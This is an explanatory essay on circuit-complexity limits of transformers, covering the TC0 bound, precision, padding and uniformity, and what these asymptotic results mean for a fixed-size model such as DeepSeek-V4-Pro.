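# What circuit-complexity bounds say about a language model of fixed size

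## Circuits, complexity classes and the theorems about transformers

Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how many logic gates it takes to solve a problem and how many of those gates must work one after another. The transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, resembles such a circuit because it has a fixed number of stages in sequence, each doing many computations in parallel. From about 2020, researchers used this resemblance to prove limits on what transformers can compute. Their best-known result is that transformers can solve only problems in a class called TC0, which most theorists believe is weak. The result concerns inputs that grow without limit, whereas a deployed model has fixed weights, roughly a hundred layers and a maximum input length.

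### Circuits, size and depth

A Boolean circuit takes bits as input and passes them along wires through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its single input. The wires never form a loop. The circuit's size is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is also the number of steps the circuit needs if every gate works as soon as its inputs are ready.

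The parity of a bit string, for example, is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. For two bits x and y, the circuit (x AND NOT y) OR (NOT x AND y) computes parity with five gates at depth 3. For 1,024 bits, one can compute the parity of each pair of bits, then pair off the results and repeat, for ten rounds in total. This takes 1,023 copies of the two-bit circuit, or 5,115 gates, at depth 30. Another circuit for 1,024 bits has a depth of only 3. It uses one AND gate for every string with an odd number of 1s and one OR gate to combine their outputs, so it needs 2^1023 AND gates.

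A more powerful gate avoids the choice between the two. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1 (or, in the other version, at most k), and a majority gate is the special case where k is half the inputs. For each odd k from 1 to 1,023, one threshold gate checks that the string has at least k ones, a second checks that it has at most k, and an AND gate combines their outputs. An OR of all the AND gates then gives the parity of 1,024 bits at depth 3 with 1,537 gates.

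A circuit takes inputs of only one length. To handle a problem at every length, theorists use a circuit family, an infinite list with one circuit for each input length. A family is uniform if one short procedure generates all its circuits.

### Big-O notation

Here n is the length of the input. A quantity f(n) is O(g(n)), read "big O of g", if there are constants C and n₀ such that f(n) ≤ C·g(n) for every n ≥ n₀. Both 3n + 50 and 1,000n are O(n). A quantity that never exceeds some constant, however long the input, is O(1). One that grows by a fixed amount each time n doubles is O(log n). Logarithms are to base 2 throughout. "Polynomial size" means at most n^k gates for some fixed k and all large n.

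The notation drops constants because they depend on choices that have little to do with the problem. If the rules had allowed a parity gate for two bits, the first large circuit above would have had 1,023 gates and depth 10 instead of 5,115 gates and depth 30, but its depth would still have grown with the logarithm of n. Theorists use growth rates because they want results that stay the same under such changes of rules. The drawback is that depth 3 and depth 3 million both count as O(1). The definition also doesn't specify n₀, so a bound may begin to hold at n = 10 or at some n larger than the length of any text ever written.

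### Six classes of problems

A complexity class is the set of all problems solvable within a given resource limit. Six classes come up often in work on transformers.

| Class | Budget | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuit families of constant depth and polynomial size, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Does the letter pair "ab" occur anywhere in a string? |
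| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates | Are more than half the bits 1? |
| NC1 | Circuit families of depth O(log n) and polynomial size, with at most two inputs per gate | Is a Boolean formula without variables true? |
| L | A step-by-step program with O(log n) bits of working memory | Does a path connect two nodes of a network whose links run both ways? |
| NL | The same memory, but the program may guess | Does a path lead from one node to another when the links are one-way? |
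| P | A program that takes a polynomial number of steps | What does a given circuit output on a given input? |

Majority and parity are the standard examples of problems outside AC0, according to the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2024). AC0 circuits have constant depth, polynomial size and no threshold gates, and they cannot compute either function. TC0 contains both, along with sorting, integer multiplication and integer division.

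*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) illustrates the step from TC0 to NC1 with two problems about formulas such as (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1). Checking that the brackets match is a TC0 problem, and transformers can do it. Working out whether the formula is true is harder, because the inner operations have to be done before the outer ones and the nesting can be deep. That problem is complete for NC1, meaning that it belongs to NC1 and every other problem in NC1 reduces to it by an easy translation. A TC0 circuit family for it would therefore yield one for every problem in NC1.

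State tracking, which means following a system with finitely many states through a sequence of updates, can also be complete for NC1. For example, suppose someone shuffles five cups according to a list of n instructions. Deciding whether every cup ends where it began is NC1-complete, even though a machine that reads the list from left to right needs to remember only which of the 120 possible arrangements the cups are in.

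The classes L and NL are defined by limits on memory. In a network of n nodes, the name of a node takes about log n bits, so a program in L can store a few names but not a list of the nodes it has visited. Graph connectivity, deciding whether a path leads from one given node to another, is complete for L when the links run both ways and for NL when they run one way. A guessing program for the one-way version stores the current node and a step counter, guesses which link to follow, and answers yes if some run of guesses reaches the target. Circuit evaluation is complete for P. It differs from formula evaluation in that a circuit can reuse a gate's output in many places and can be nearly as deep as it is large.

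The classes nest, if one takes suitably uniform versions of the circuit classes:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

Researchers have proved that the first two classes differ. For each of the other neighbouring pairs, no one has proved that the larger class contains a problem that the smaller one doesn't.

### One forward pass

A language model takes a text as a sequence of n tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the network on those tokens to predict the next one.

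A transformer begins with the embedding, which turns each token and its position into a vector, or list of numbers. The network then keeps one vector per position, called the residual stream. The number of entries in this vector is the model's width. Each layer computes something from the residual stream and adds the result back, first in an attention step and then in a feed-forward step. The number of layers is the model's depth.

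Attention moves information between positions. At each position i the layer multiplies the vector by three learned matrices and so obtains a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The score of position j for position i is the product of query and key, scaled by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σⱼ′ exp(sᵢⱼ′)

The result at position i is the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. A layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel and adds up their results. In a model that generates text, position i uses only itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward step then handles each position separately. In its simplest form, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Most designs also rescale the vectors before or after each step, an operation called layer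 normalization.

After the last layer, the output step converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and another softmax turns these scores into probabilities.

A transformer can compute all positions within a layer at the same time, but it has to compute the layers in order. Because a model of fixed size has a fixed number of layers, a text of a million tokens passes through as many layers as a text of ten.

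### The theorem and its proof

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this picture into a theorem. Take any transformer with d layers whose values have at most c·log n bits on inputs of n tokens, where c and d do not change with n. Then there is a uniform family of threshold circuits, of polynomial size, that computes the same function at depth

3 + (9 + 2a)d

where a is the depth of a circuit that adds up n such numbers. Since a, too, stays the same as n grows, the whole expression is a constant, and the transformer can solve only problems in uniform TC0. "Uniform" here means that a program with O(log n) bits of memory can print the circuit for length n.

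The number of bits per value is the model's precision. It is set to log n because identifying one of n positions takes that many bits. A value of that size can point to a token or hold a count up to n, but it cannot store the whole text, so the network must spread the work over many positions. If the precision stays constant while n grows, the class shrinks to AC0, because the network can no longer represent an average over all positions finely enough to count, as *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) explains.

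The proof replaces each operation of the network with a circuit. Its main tool is a lookup table. A function whose input has only c·log n bits has at most 2^(c·log n) = n^c possible inputs. A separate AND gate can recognise each input, and one OR gate per output bit can combine the AND gates for the inputs on which that bit should be 1. Together with NOT gates, this gives a circuit of depth 3 and polynomial size for any function with an input this short.

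- For the embedding, one table per position maps the token and its position to a vector. This is the 3 at the front of the formula.
- For the attention scores, a table takes the vectors of two positions and outputs their score, for all pairs at once, at depth 3.
- The softmax needs the sum of n scores as its denominator. No table can hold n separate numbers, so this step uses an addition circuit of depth a.
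- Dividing a score by that sum and multiplying the result into a vector involves only short inputs again, so a table of depth 3 is enough.
- A second addition circuit of depth a forms the weighted average over all positions.
- The feed-forward step, the layer normalization and the addition to the residual stream all act on one position at a time, and one last table of depth 3 covers them together.

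Each layer adds 3 + a + 3 + a + 3 = 9 + 2a to the circuit's depth. Only the two additions need threshold gates. The parity circuit for 1,024 bits is a small example of why these gates suffice, because parity is the last binary digit of a sum, the number of ones. To add real numbers, Merrill and Sabharwal shift each floating-point number until it becomes a whole number. Its exponent has only O(log n) bits, so the whole number has polynomially many. A classical threshold circuit adds these whole numbers exactly, and a final step cuts the sum back to c·log n bits, which introduces a small rounding error that the definition of the transformer allows. The circuits are uniform because the program that prints them needs little more than a few counters, for the layer, the position and the table row.

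This construction produces very large circuits, because the proof treats the entire vector at a position as a single string of c·log n bits. Suppose a model has 10,000 numbers of 16 bits at each position and an input of a million tokens. The vector then has 160,000 bits and log n is about 20, so c is about 8,000 and the table for one position has roughly n^8,000 rows. That is still polynomial in n, which is all the theorem requires, but it shows how large a circuit of "polynomial size" can be. A circuit that carried out the multiplications directly would be far smaller.

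### How far the bound reaches

The same two researchers soon tightened the result in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022). They showed that it holds under a stricter kind of uniformity, in which a procedure answers any question about the circuit's gates and wires in O(log n) time. They also noted that the result still holds when the model predicts a next token instead of a yes or no, and when attention is restricted to earlier positions. The proof covers only one forward pass, so it does not apply once the model adds its own output to its input and runs again.

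Chiang proved that transformers with softmax attention stay in uniform TC0 even if their numbers have polynomially many bits, say n² or n⁵ instead of c·log n. This largely answers the objection that the bound might come from the rounding. A lookup table for n² bits would have 2^(n²) rows, too many to be usable, so Chiang's proof relies on TC0 circuits doing the arithmetic directly. Even on numbers this long, they can add or multiply n of them, divide one by another, and approximate square roots and exponentials with the first terms of a series.

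Addition needed a new method, because an exponent with polynomially many bits would make the shifted whole numbers exponentially long. Chiang sorts the summands into blocks of similar magnitude and sums each block exactly. The block with the largest sum determines the rounded result, except in a rounding tie, when the sign of the second-largest block determines which way to round.

Chiang has two further results. The first covers an idealised kind of attention that divides its weight equally among the best-scoring positions. It involves no rounding, but it leaves out layer normalization. The second shows that uniform TC0 circuits can approximate the final output of any softmax transformer with at most an exponentially small error. This also covers exact transformers, provided their outputs for yes and no stay further than this error from the dividing line between the two. Chiang concedes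 that such precision is far beyond anything practical. After these results, adding more bits of precision no longer looks like a promising way to escape the TC0 bound. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that transformers with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding token positions, also stay within this bound.

These are all upper bounds, and they may be loose. Attention over n tokens makes about n² comparisons per layer, while a TC0 family may have n³ or n¹⁰ gates, so an ordinary transformer probably cannot solve every problem in TC0. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) get an exact match by appending padding, meaningless tokens that give the network more parallel workspace. With polynomially many padding tokens and one simple procedure that builds the network for each input length, transformers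 whose precision grows with n can solve exactly the problems in TC0, and those with constant precision exactly the problems in AC0. Additional width, or precision beyond O(log n), does not let them solve more problems.

A less often quoted result shows what transformers can compute. Merrill and Sabharwal proved, by constructing the network's weights, that a transformer with 2d layers can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d if the input includes a description of the circuit. A single pass can therefore carry out quite elaborate instructions if they can be written as a shallow enough circuit.

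### What "transformers cannot solve X" rests on

The theorem alone does not identify any problem that transformers cannot solve. An impossibility result, a proof that no network within stated limits can solve a problem, also requires showing that the problem lies outside TC0. For nearly all problems of interest, nobody knows how to prove this. Researchers usually choose a problem that is complete for a class containing TC0 and assume that the two classes differ.

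If TC0 ≠ NC1, no log-precision transformer can evaluate all Boolean formulas or track all shuffles of five cups in one pass. For graph connectivity, the corresponding assumption is TC0 ≠ L if the links run both ways and TC0 ≠ NL if they run one way. Merrill and Sabharwal's list of problems these transformers can't solve includes solving systems of linear equations and deciding whether an arbitrary context-free grammar generates a given string, both assuming TC0 ≠ P. It also includes deciding whether a logical formula is satisfiable, assuming TC0 ≠ NP, where NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

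TC0 ≠ NC1 is the strongest of these assumptions. Because the classes nest, it implies all the others, while TC0 could differ from P and still equal NC1. A claim about evaluating circuits therefore rests on a weaker assumption than a claim about evaluating formulas or tracking states, although the latter two come up more often in discussions of language models. Strobl and colleagues describe TC0 ≠ NC1 as widely believed, and *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) states it as a numbered conjecture on which its hardness result depends. A few problems need no such assumption. For example, the permanent of a matrix, a relative of the determinant, provably lies outside the stricter uniform version of TC0.

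When someone applies this argument to a real model, the weak point is probably the meaning of "cannot solve", not these conjectures. If a problem lies outside TC0, a fixed transformer must fail on it at infinitely many input lengths. If it failed at only finitely many, lookup tables could correct the circuits for those lengths, and the problem would lie in TC0 after all. But at each length where the transformer fails, it may fail on only one of an astronomical number of inputs, and the proof doesn't show where the first failure occurs. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their negative results hold for "large enough" n, and that a transformer may solve the same problems easily when n is small.

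The difficulty is greater when input length is capped, because there are then only finitely many possible inputs, and a lookup table of depth 3 can in principle hold the answers to all of them. Strobl and colleagues observe that many language classes become identical under such a cap. They still defend the study of unbounded inputs, arguing that the maximum length keeps growing and that some of the theory seems to apply at modest lengths. Their example is that transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. But the TC0 bound did not cause that failure, since parity lies in TC0 and the same survey cites a construction of a transformer that computes it.

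For a model with 100 layers, the circuit depth in the theorem is 903 + 200a. This number is constant in the theorem's sense because it does not change as the input length n goes to infinity, but a deployed model has a maximum input length. At a million tokens, log n is about 20, and it would reach 100 only at about 10³⁰ tokens. So for any realistic input, the number of layers exceeds log n, even though log n eventually outgrows any constant. This leaves open what membership in TC0 implies for a particular model with about a hundred layers and a capped input.

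## What the theorems let grow and what a deployed model holds fixed

A theorem about transformers describes what happens as the input length n grows. Other quantities usually grow with n, and which ones do depends on the theorem. In a deployed model these other quantities are all constants, so the first check is to identify which quantities in the theorem depend on n.

### The quantities

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey the usual assumptions. The numbers of layers and attention heads are always constant. Width and precision may depend on the input length n, and precision is commonly a multiple of log n. The input length is not a parameter of the transformer, because in theory one transformer can read inputs of any length, just as a finite automaton can. Real models do have a cap, such as the survey's example of 256k tokens.

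DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek whose weights anyone can download, is a convenient comparison. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives 61 layers, a width of 7,168 and 1.6 trillion weights. The model uses only 49 billion of those weights per token, because each feed-forward step uses a few of 384 alternative blocks, called experts. Documentation from the chip maker NVIDIA gives the V4 family a vocabulary of 129,280 tokens and a limit of 1,048,576 positions. NVIDIA's page on this particular model, *deepseek ai deepseek v4 pro*, lists 4-bit numbers for the experts and 8-bit numbers for the other weights. The reference page *DeepSeek V4 Pro* lists 128 attention heads and gives the 16-bit format bf16 as the native data type.

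| Quantity | Usual assumption in the theorems | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Input length n | Grows without limit | At most 1,048,576 tokens |
| Vocabulary | Constant | 129,280 tokens |
| Layers | Constant in the TC0 results; a power of log n in results on models that run the same layers repeatedly | 61 |
| Attention heads | Constant | 128 |
| Width | Constant, a multiple of log n, or polynomial in n | 7,168 |
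| Precision | Constant in the AC0 results; a multiple of log n, or polynomial in n, in the TC0 results | 4 or 8 bits for stored weights, 16 bits for the native data type |
| Padding tokens | None, or polynomially many | None by default; any that a user adds count towards the input limit |
| Weights | One set for all lengths, or a new set for each length | One set of 1.6 trillion |

Nothing in the last column depends on n. V4-Flash has the same input limit as V4-Pro but is smaller, with 43 layers and a width of 4,096, and its successor has 40 layers, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). DeepSeek extended V4-Pro's context window from 64k tokens by a factor of 16 and kept the model at 61 layers. Developers choose width and depth mainly to suit their budget.

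The row on padding shows how much a theorem can require. Svete and colleagues proved that transformers match TC0 exactly when they are given polynomially many padding tokens. If a problem required n² padding tokens for an input of n tokens, V4-Pro would run out of positions on inputs longer than 1,023 tokens. If it required n³, V4-Pro would run out on inputs longer than 101 tokens.

### A capped input and the lookup table

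A single model with a capped input computes a finite function, meaning one with finitely many possible inputs. Every finite function lies in all six classes from AC0 to P, so membership in any of these classes, taken literally, gives no information about such a model.

Any yes-or-no question about texts of up to 1,048,576 tokens lies in AC0, the smallest of the classes. For each length up to that cap, the circuit can be a depth-3 lookup table of all the answers, and for every greater length it can output 0. The largest table is enormous, but its size doesn't change as n goes to infinity, so the family has constant depth and polynomial size, and it needs no majority gates. The family is also uniform, because the procedure that generates the circuits can contain the finite list of tables.

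The same argument applies to circuit evaluation, which is P-complete, when circuit descriptions are limited to a million tokens. It also applies to deciding whether a program of at most a million tokens ever halts. No algorithm can decide this for programs of every length, but a table of the correct answers for programs up to that limit exists, whether or not anyone can find it.

One could also extend the model's function beyond the cap with a different rule, such as one that evaluates circuits on all longer inputs. The extended function would then be complete for P. So the class depends entirely on inputs that the model can never receive. It is true that a particular model "is in TC0", but this is equally true of any device that reads at most a million tokens, whatever it computes.

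With 100,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions, a table listing the model's prediction for every possible input would need 100,000^1,000 = 10^5,000 entries. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) studies such a table. It treats every possible text in the window as a state, and each predicted token as a move from one state to the next. A toy model with two tokens and a window of three positions has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and the researchers filled in the full 14-by-14 table of transition probabilities by giving the model every possible input. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the paper estimates that the table would have about 10^9,632 non-zero entries, compared with 5 × 10^11 tokens of training text.

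A real network's weights have room for such a table only when the inputs are very short. At 16 bits each, V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion weights would hold about 2.6 × 10^13 bits. There are about 1.7 × 10^10 possible two-token inputs, so the weights would have room for a yes-or-no answer to every one. There are about 2.2 × 10^15 possible three-token inputs, and the weights would have room for answers to roughly one in eighty. Each setting of the weights gives one function, and there are vastly more yes-or-no functions on three tokens than there are settings, so a network of this shape can compute almost none of these functions, even though all of them are in AC0.

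Most of them are also patternless tables that nobody would want to compute. The useful problems follow short rules, and for those the question is how large a network a given input size requires. *Every Bit Counts* (2026) answers this exactly for one small case, in which the network must decide whether two m-bit strings, placed in the input in a specified layout, are equal. A transformer with one layer, one attention head and a single number as its value vector needs at least m/2 bits of precision, rounded up, and a construction with fixed-point numbers shows that this many suffice. With 16 bits of precision, such a network can compare 32-bit strings, but it needs 17 to compare 33-bit strings. The result doesn't depend on a limit as n goes to infinity or on a conjecture about complexity classes. But it covers only one head in one layer, so it sets no comparable limit for V4-Pro, which has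 61 layers of 128 heads.

### Precision and counting

The theoretical assumptions and the hardware are easiest to compare on precision. The bf16 format has eight significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 256, but the next one it can represent is 258. The 32-bit format fp32 has 24 significant digits and can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216. Counting a million positions takes about 20 bits, which is too many for a single bf16 number but not for an fp32 number.

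Suppose a model spreads its attention evenly over 1,048,576 tokens, and each token adds 1 to the softmax denominator. If the hardware rounds to bf16 after every addition, the running total stops at 256, because 257 lies halfway between the bf16 numbers 256 and 258 and the standard rule rounds it down to 256. Each token then gets a weight of 1/256, and the weights add up to 4,096 instead of 1. If the hardware adds in fp32 and rounds to bf16 only at the end, the denominator is exact. Other large totals are slightly wrong, since neighbouring bf16 numbers just below a million are 4,096 apart. The error is less than half a percent, which hardly matters for an average but makes it impossible to tell whether the total is odd or even.

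Theorists also disagree about when rounding happens. Chiang assumes that the network adds n numbers exactly and then rounds once, but mentions that others argue for rounding after each addition. Anyone applying a theorem about precision therefore has to check both the number of bits and when rounding occurs.

Some theorems keep the precision fixed while n grows. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) assumes that every weight and every intermediate result belongs to one finite set of numbers, which is the same for every input length. For a 16-bit format, the set has at most 65,536 members. Constant precision confines transformers to AC0 because every counter in such a network has a maximum value, which a long enough input will exceed. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, transformers remain confined to AC0 even if the width is polynomial in n and the model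 may write about log n tokens of intermediate reasoning.

Extra width doesn't make up for fixed precision. Svete and colleagues define volume as width times precision, which is the number of bits at each position. V4-Pro has 7,168 × 16 = 114,688 bits per position in bf16, far more than the 20 needed to tell a million positions apart, and it can store an address across three numbers. But a padded model can reach TC0 only if the growth in volume comes from precision. Precision that grows with log n is then enough, even at constant width.

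At a million tokens, constant and growing precision differ much less than the names of the classes suggest. A network limited to bf16 could count in stages, first within blocks of 256 positions and then across blocks, splitting the results into digits and carrying between stages. Three stages would reach 256³, which is again 16,777,216 and enough for this model's whole window. The number of stages needed grows with log n, so no constant number is enough for all lengths.

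We still have to choose which assumption to use for a real model, whose precision is certainly constant. *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) assumes constant precision and a width that grows with log n, because developers have been making their models larger while storing the numbers more coarsely. For the lengths used in practice, however, the TC0 assumption of logarithmic precision may be the better description. At about a million tokens, log n is 20, so the 32 bits of fp32 are 1.6·log n, and they exceed log n for every context window built so far. Svete and colleagues also point out that their constructions need growing precision only for the intermediate values the network computes, so the weights can stay coarse. V4-Pro's 4-bit experts are therefore no reason to place it in AC0, since the relevant precision is the one in which the hardware adds.

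At a polynomial precision of n² bits per number, a single number would take up about 137 gigabytes for a million tokens. For idealised attention without rounding, Chiang's bound on the bits per number grows as n^L, where L is the number of layers. For 61 layers and a million tokens, this factor is about 10^367. These figures support Chiang's remark that such precision is far from practical. For more realistic settings, Chiang suggests studying transformers whose outputs differ from the decision threshold by at least one over a polynomial in n, since about log n bits are enough for that accuracy.

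### Constant work per token

*llms and computation complexity*, a post on the forum LessWrong from the time of GPT-4, makes an informal version of the complexity argument without using circuits. It starts from the fact that a language model does the same amount of work for each token, however hard the token is to predict. The post compares completing "United States of America" with its last word to completing a sentence with the result of applying SHA-1, a standard function that scrambles data into a 160-bit code, 500 times to a short string. It argues that the model cannot complete the second sentence correctly, because then all problems would be solvable in constant time. The post concludes that near-term catastrophe from such models is less likely.

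The author also tried some problems on GPT-4 and estimated that the model could handle problems of up to about n² steps without writing out its work. It sorted 100 numbers correctly. It squared a 3-by-3 matrix correctly when it wrote out the steps, but got every entry wrong when it didn't. When asked to pick four numbers from a list that added up to a target, it gave three from the list and a fourth that wasn't on it.

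Several commenters objected to the word "constant". One pointed out that a larger model has a larger constant. A huge transformer with a circuit for SHA-1 built into its layers 500 times over, for example, would handle short strings in one pass. It would still fail on strings beyond some length, so this wouldn't make all problems solvable in constant time. Another commenter noted that a human with a finite time to think also performs only O(1) computation. The author accepted the main point and compared it to multiplying in one's head, which works in one step for numbers up to 20 and needs paper beyond that.

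The replies are right about the logic. If the context is capped, every procedure that always finishes takes O(1) steps, even one that takes 2^n steps, because n never exceeds the cap. Constant work per token therefore doesn't rule out any such procedure. If the context is not capped, the premise is false for standard attention, where the work for a new token grows with the number of tokens before it. The experiments don't support the argument either. Multiplying two 3-by-3 matrices takes 27 multiplications and 18 additions, and the author estimates that GPT-4 used tens of trillions of operations to write out the solution. A shortage of arithmetic operations does not explain why it failed when it answered directly.

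One commenter objected that the constant a problem needs still grows as fast as the asymptotic bound, and that GPT's constant was not big enough. This claim about sizes can be checked only with numbers. Another commenter proposed restating the whole argument in terms of specific sizes, by asking for the smallest network that can solve a given problem at a given size, or for the problem size beyond which no affordable network can solve it.

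V4-Pro uses 49 billion weights per token, and each takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the constant is roughly 10^11 operations. The SHA-1 example, which applies the function to a short string 500 times, takes on the order of half a million operations on 32-bit words. Even if the network needed a thousand of its own operations for each of these, the total would be less than one percent of 10^11. The difficulty is that each of SHA-1's 80 rounds starts from the result of the one before, so 500 applications form a chain of 40,000 rounds, while the model has only 61 layers.

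## Families of networks and one fixed network

If a theorem lets the width grow with the input length n, it does not describe a single network, because networks of different widths have different weight matrices. Svete and colleagues point out that each length then needs its own model. The second check is therefore whether a claim concerns one network at all lengths or a separate network for each length.

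### Uniform families, nonuniform families and advice

A nonuniform family can use an unrelated network for each input length, as long as each network is within the size limit, and it doesn't require a method for finding them. In an L-uniform family, a single program with O(log n) bits of working memory must output the network for any given length n. A fully uniform family uses the same weights for every length. A deployed model does too, but only up to its maximum length.

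Another way to describe nonuniformity is advice, an extra input that depends on the length of the actual input but not on its content. A program with advice receives one fixed string for all inputs of length 10, another for all inputs of length 11, and so on. The string for inputs of length n can contain anything, as long as its length is polynomial in n. Advice is equivalent to a free choice of circuit for each input length, because the string can describe that circuit.

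### An undecidable problem in AC0

The following problem, about strings of 0s and 1s, shows an odd consequence of being free to choose a separate network for each input length. All computer programs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The correct answer for a string of n ones is yes if program n eventually halts and no if it runs forever. The correct answer for any string containing a 0 is no.

At each length n, only the string of n ones can get the answer yes. If program n halts, the circuit for length n is a single AND gate connected to all n bits, which outputs 1 only for that string. If program n never halts, the circuit always outputs 0. These circuits have constant depth and almost no gates, so the family meets the requirements of nonuniform AC0, and hence of nonuniform TC0.

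But no algorithm can solve this problem. Such an algorithm, run on a string of n ones, would determine whether program n halts. That would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A family of circuits can still solve the problem because the family can exist even if no algorithm can generate it. At each length, one of two trivial circuits is correct, but no algorithm can pick the right one for every length.

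The argument depends on writing the program's number in unary, as n ones. Each length then corresponds to one program, so one bit per length is enough. In binary, exponentially many programs would have numbers of the same length, and a table of their answers would exceed polynomial size.

Merrill and Sabharwal call nonuniform families physically unrealizable because their descriptions are infinitely long. They proved their TC0 bound first for nonuniform circuits and then for uniform ones, using the same circuits and depth. The uniform proof also assumes that a program with little memory can compute the network's operations. Without this assumption, the position embedding at position n could contain a bit indicating whether program n halts. The network could then solve the unary halting problem by reading this bit at the last position.

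### A circuit in the prompt

Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for evaluating a circuit described in the input also works when the description is supplied as advice. If the advice for inputs of length n describes the circuit for that length, transformers with polynomially long advice can solve every problem in nonuniform TC0.

For the unary halting problem, the prompt would contain n ones and the description of a trivial circuit, and one ordinary transformer would answer correctly for every n. Whoever wrote the prompt would supply all the knowledge about which programs halt. Without advice, these transformers can solve only decidable problems, because an algorithm can run the network.

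Polynomially long advice can still be too long for a real context window. Merrill and Sabharwal's notation for circuits writes each pointer to a gate in unary, so a pointer to gate 100 takes about 100 symbols. In this notation, the depth-3 circuit for the parity of n bits takes slightly more than n³/2 symbols. At one token per symbol, the circuit for about 125 bits would fill DeepSeek-V4-Pro's million-token window. Binary pointers would be much shorter, but the number of connections in the circuit still grows as n².

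### Impossibility results and constructions

An impossibility result against nonuniform families is stronger than one against uniform families, because it rules out every choice of networks, including those that a procedure could generate. If a result rules out only uniform families, a suitable network may still exist at every input length, with no single procedure that generates them all. For example, no uniform family solves the unary halting problem, yet a trivial circuit solves it at each length. A result against uniform families therefore implies nothing by itself about a model with a capped input.

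The permanent of a matrix is a less artificial example. The proof that it lies outside TC0 covers only strictly uniform circuit families, so it doesn't rule out small, shallow threshold circuits that compute the permanent at every input length. Even a proof that covers nonuniform families applies to a particular length only if it gives an explicit size bound for that length.

The strongest constructions give one set of weights that works at every input length. A nonuniform construction, which can use a different network for each length, is enough for a model with a capped input. If the model can pad shorter inputs to its maximum length, it has to match only the network for that length. That network must also be small enough to fit within the model's fixed size.

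A nonuniform construction does not guarantee anything about longer inputs, because the network for length N + 1 may have entirely different weights from the one for length N. It also does not show that training would find the weights, a limitation that uniform constructions share.

### Two constructions for state tracking

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that shallow transformers can track the state of any system with finitely many states. An obvious way to track T updates is to use one layer per update. The paper defines a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each T, whose depth grows more slowly than T.

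The general construction uses about log T layers. It treats each input symbol as a function from states to states, such as a shuffle of five cups, and combines neighbouring functions. Each further round doubles the length of input summarised at each position, much as the logarithmic-depth parity circuit combines bits in pairs.

For many systems, though not for the shuffles of five cups, Liu and colleagues give a second construction whose depth does not depend on T. For parity, one attention step counts the ones, and the feed-forward step stores which counts are odd. A network built for T = 100 stores the answers for counts from 0 to 100 but not for 101. For a million tokens, the feed-forward step would need on the order of a million units. The number of units would not have to grow with T if they used a periodic function such as the sine.

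Some solutions meet the definition of a shortcut, but Liu and colleagues set them aside as uninteresting. One of them splits an input of length T into √T chunks and has each layer process one chunk by brute force. With two input symbols, this takes a width of about 2^√T, which grows faster than any polynomial in T. At T = 100, however, the network needs ten layers and a width of about 1,024, which makes it smaller than many deployed models. At T = 1,000,000, it needs a thousand layers and a width of about 2^1,000. Requiring polynomial width therefore excludes a solution that would be practical for short inputs.

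Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, argue that it is unclear whether a standard transformer could carry out Liu and colleagues' logarithmic-depth construction. The construction's weights depend on the input length and the network's depth. It also omits residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, and assumes unusual position encodings.

Their own construction repeats one block of layers about log n times with the same weights each time. It recognises any regular language, which is the yes-or-no version of state tracking, at every input length. The difficulty is that the weights must coordinate the flow of information between positions without knowing the length in advance. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a seven-layer routine for dividing whole numbers by a given number m:

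- Each position i looks for the position whose number equals i/m. If there is one, i is a multiple of m and the matching position gives the quotient.
- Every position copies the quotient from the nearest multiple of m at or before it.
- It then counts the positions with the same quotient, leaving out the first. This count is the remainder.
- To divide some number a no larger than i, position i reads the results stored at position a.

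Liu and colleagues' parity network needs a memorised table that grows with T. Here the input's positions serve as the table, so the table grows with the input and the network's weights don't have to change.

In this construction, the number of repetitions still grows with log n, and the precision must be at least some multiple of log n bits. The proof also assumes idealised attention instead of softmax. If the input is capped at N tokens, writing out the repetitions as separate layers gives an ordinary transformer of fixed depth. A fully uniform construction therefore includes the result for a capped model as a special case.

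### Uniformity in padded transformers

Padding tokens reduce the difference between using one set of weights for all input lengths and using a separate set for each length. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) matched padded transformers of fixed depth to TC0, using the same weights at every length. Svete and colleagues later compared such networks with L-uniform families.

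They find that separate weights for each input length don't let the network solve any more problems if it repeats a block of layers at least about log n times and its precision grows with n. Circuits of logarithmic depth can carry out any computation that needs only O(log n) bits of memory, so a network that repeats its layers this many times can itself run the program that would have printed its weights.

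The proof of this equivalence does not work at constant depth. Padded networks with one set of weights solve the problems in TC0 under the strictest uniformity condition, while L-uniform families solve those in L-uniform TC0. The second class contains the first and may be larger. The results for one set of weights also assume the idealised attention. Svete and colleagues leave open whether softmax attention can match it without changing the weights, because the sharpness of the softmax must change with the input length.

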